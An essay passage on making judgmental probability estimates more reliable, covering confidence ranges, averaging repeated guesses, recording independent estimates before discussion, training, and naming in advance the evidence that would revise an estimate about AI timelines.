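People can state a range with every guess and say what it means, for example that they are 90% confident their answer would still fall inside it after another week of thought. Readers can use the range to judge how far to adjust the guess towards a prior and whether two options can be ranked. Stating a range may not improve the best guess itself. Some researchers ask people to build the range first in the hope that it will, but the experiments in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found little benefit.

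Repeating an estimate on different days shows how much it depends on passing mood, and averaging the answers removes some of the noise. Kauk asked each model the same question five times. Lasting differences between the models and their settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers and 85% of the variation in five-answer averages. People gain less from repeating an estimate because they remember their previous answers, especially if they answer again right away. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that averaging in a second guess from the same person helped about a tenth as much as averaging in someone else's guess, or about a third as much if the second guess came three weeks later.

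If Taylor's guesses varied by 10 percentage points from day to day and she filled in her table on five well-separated days without looking at her earlier answers, the random error in her average could fall to about 4.5 points. Averaging would not correct an error in an assumption she made on all five days, such as the 50% risk of extreme concentration under Chinese dominance, and she needs other people to find errors of that kind.

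Those people should write down their own estimates before they talk. If Taylor and MacAskill had each recorded a first version of the table before talking to each other, readers could tell whether they reached 50% for China separately or one took it from the other. Readers could also see how far each had moved, and in which rows. Some training beforehand may help too. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, about work at Open Philanthropy, highlights an experiment in which forecasters took one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning.

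Finally, authors can publish their inputs, the exact wording of each question and the evidence that would change their answers. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing such triggers in advance. For example, they suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. An author who can't explain why she chose 65% may still be able to say what evidence would lower her estimate to 50%, and readers can then check whether she revises it when that evidence appears.
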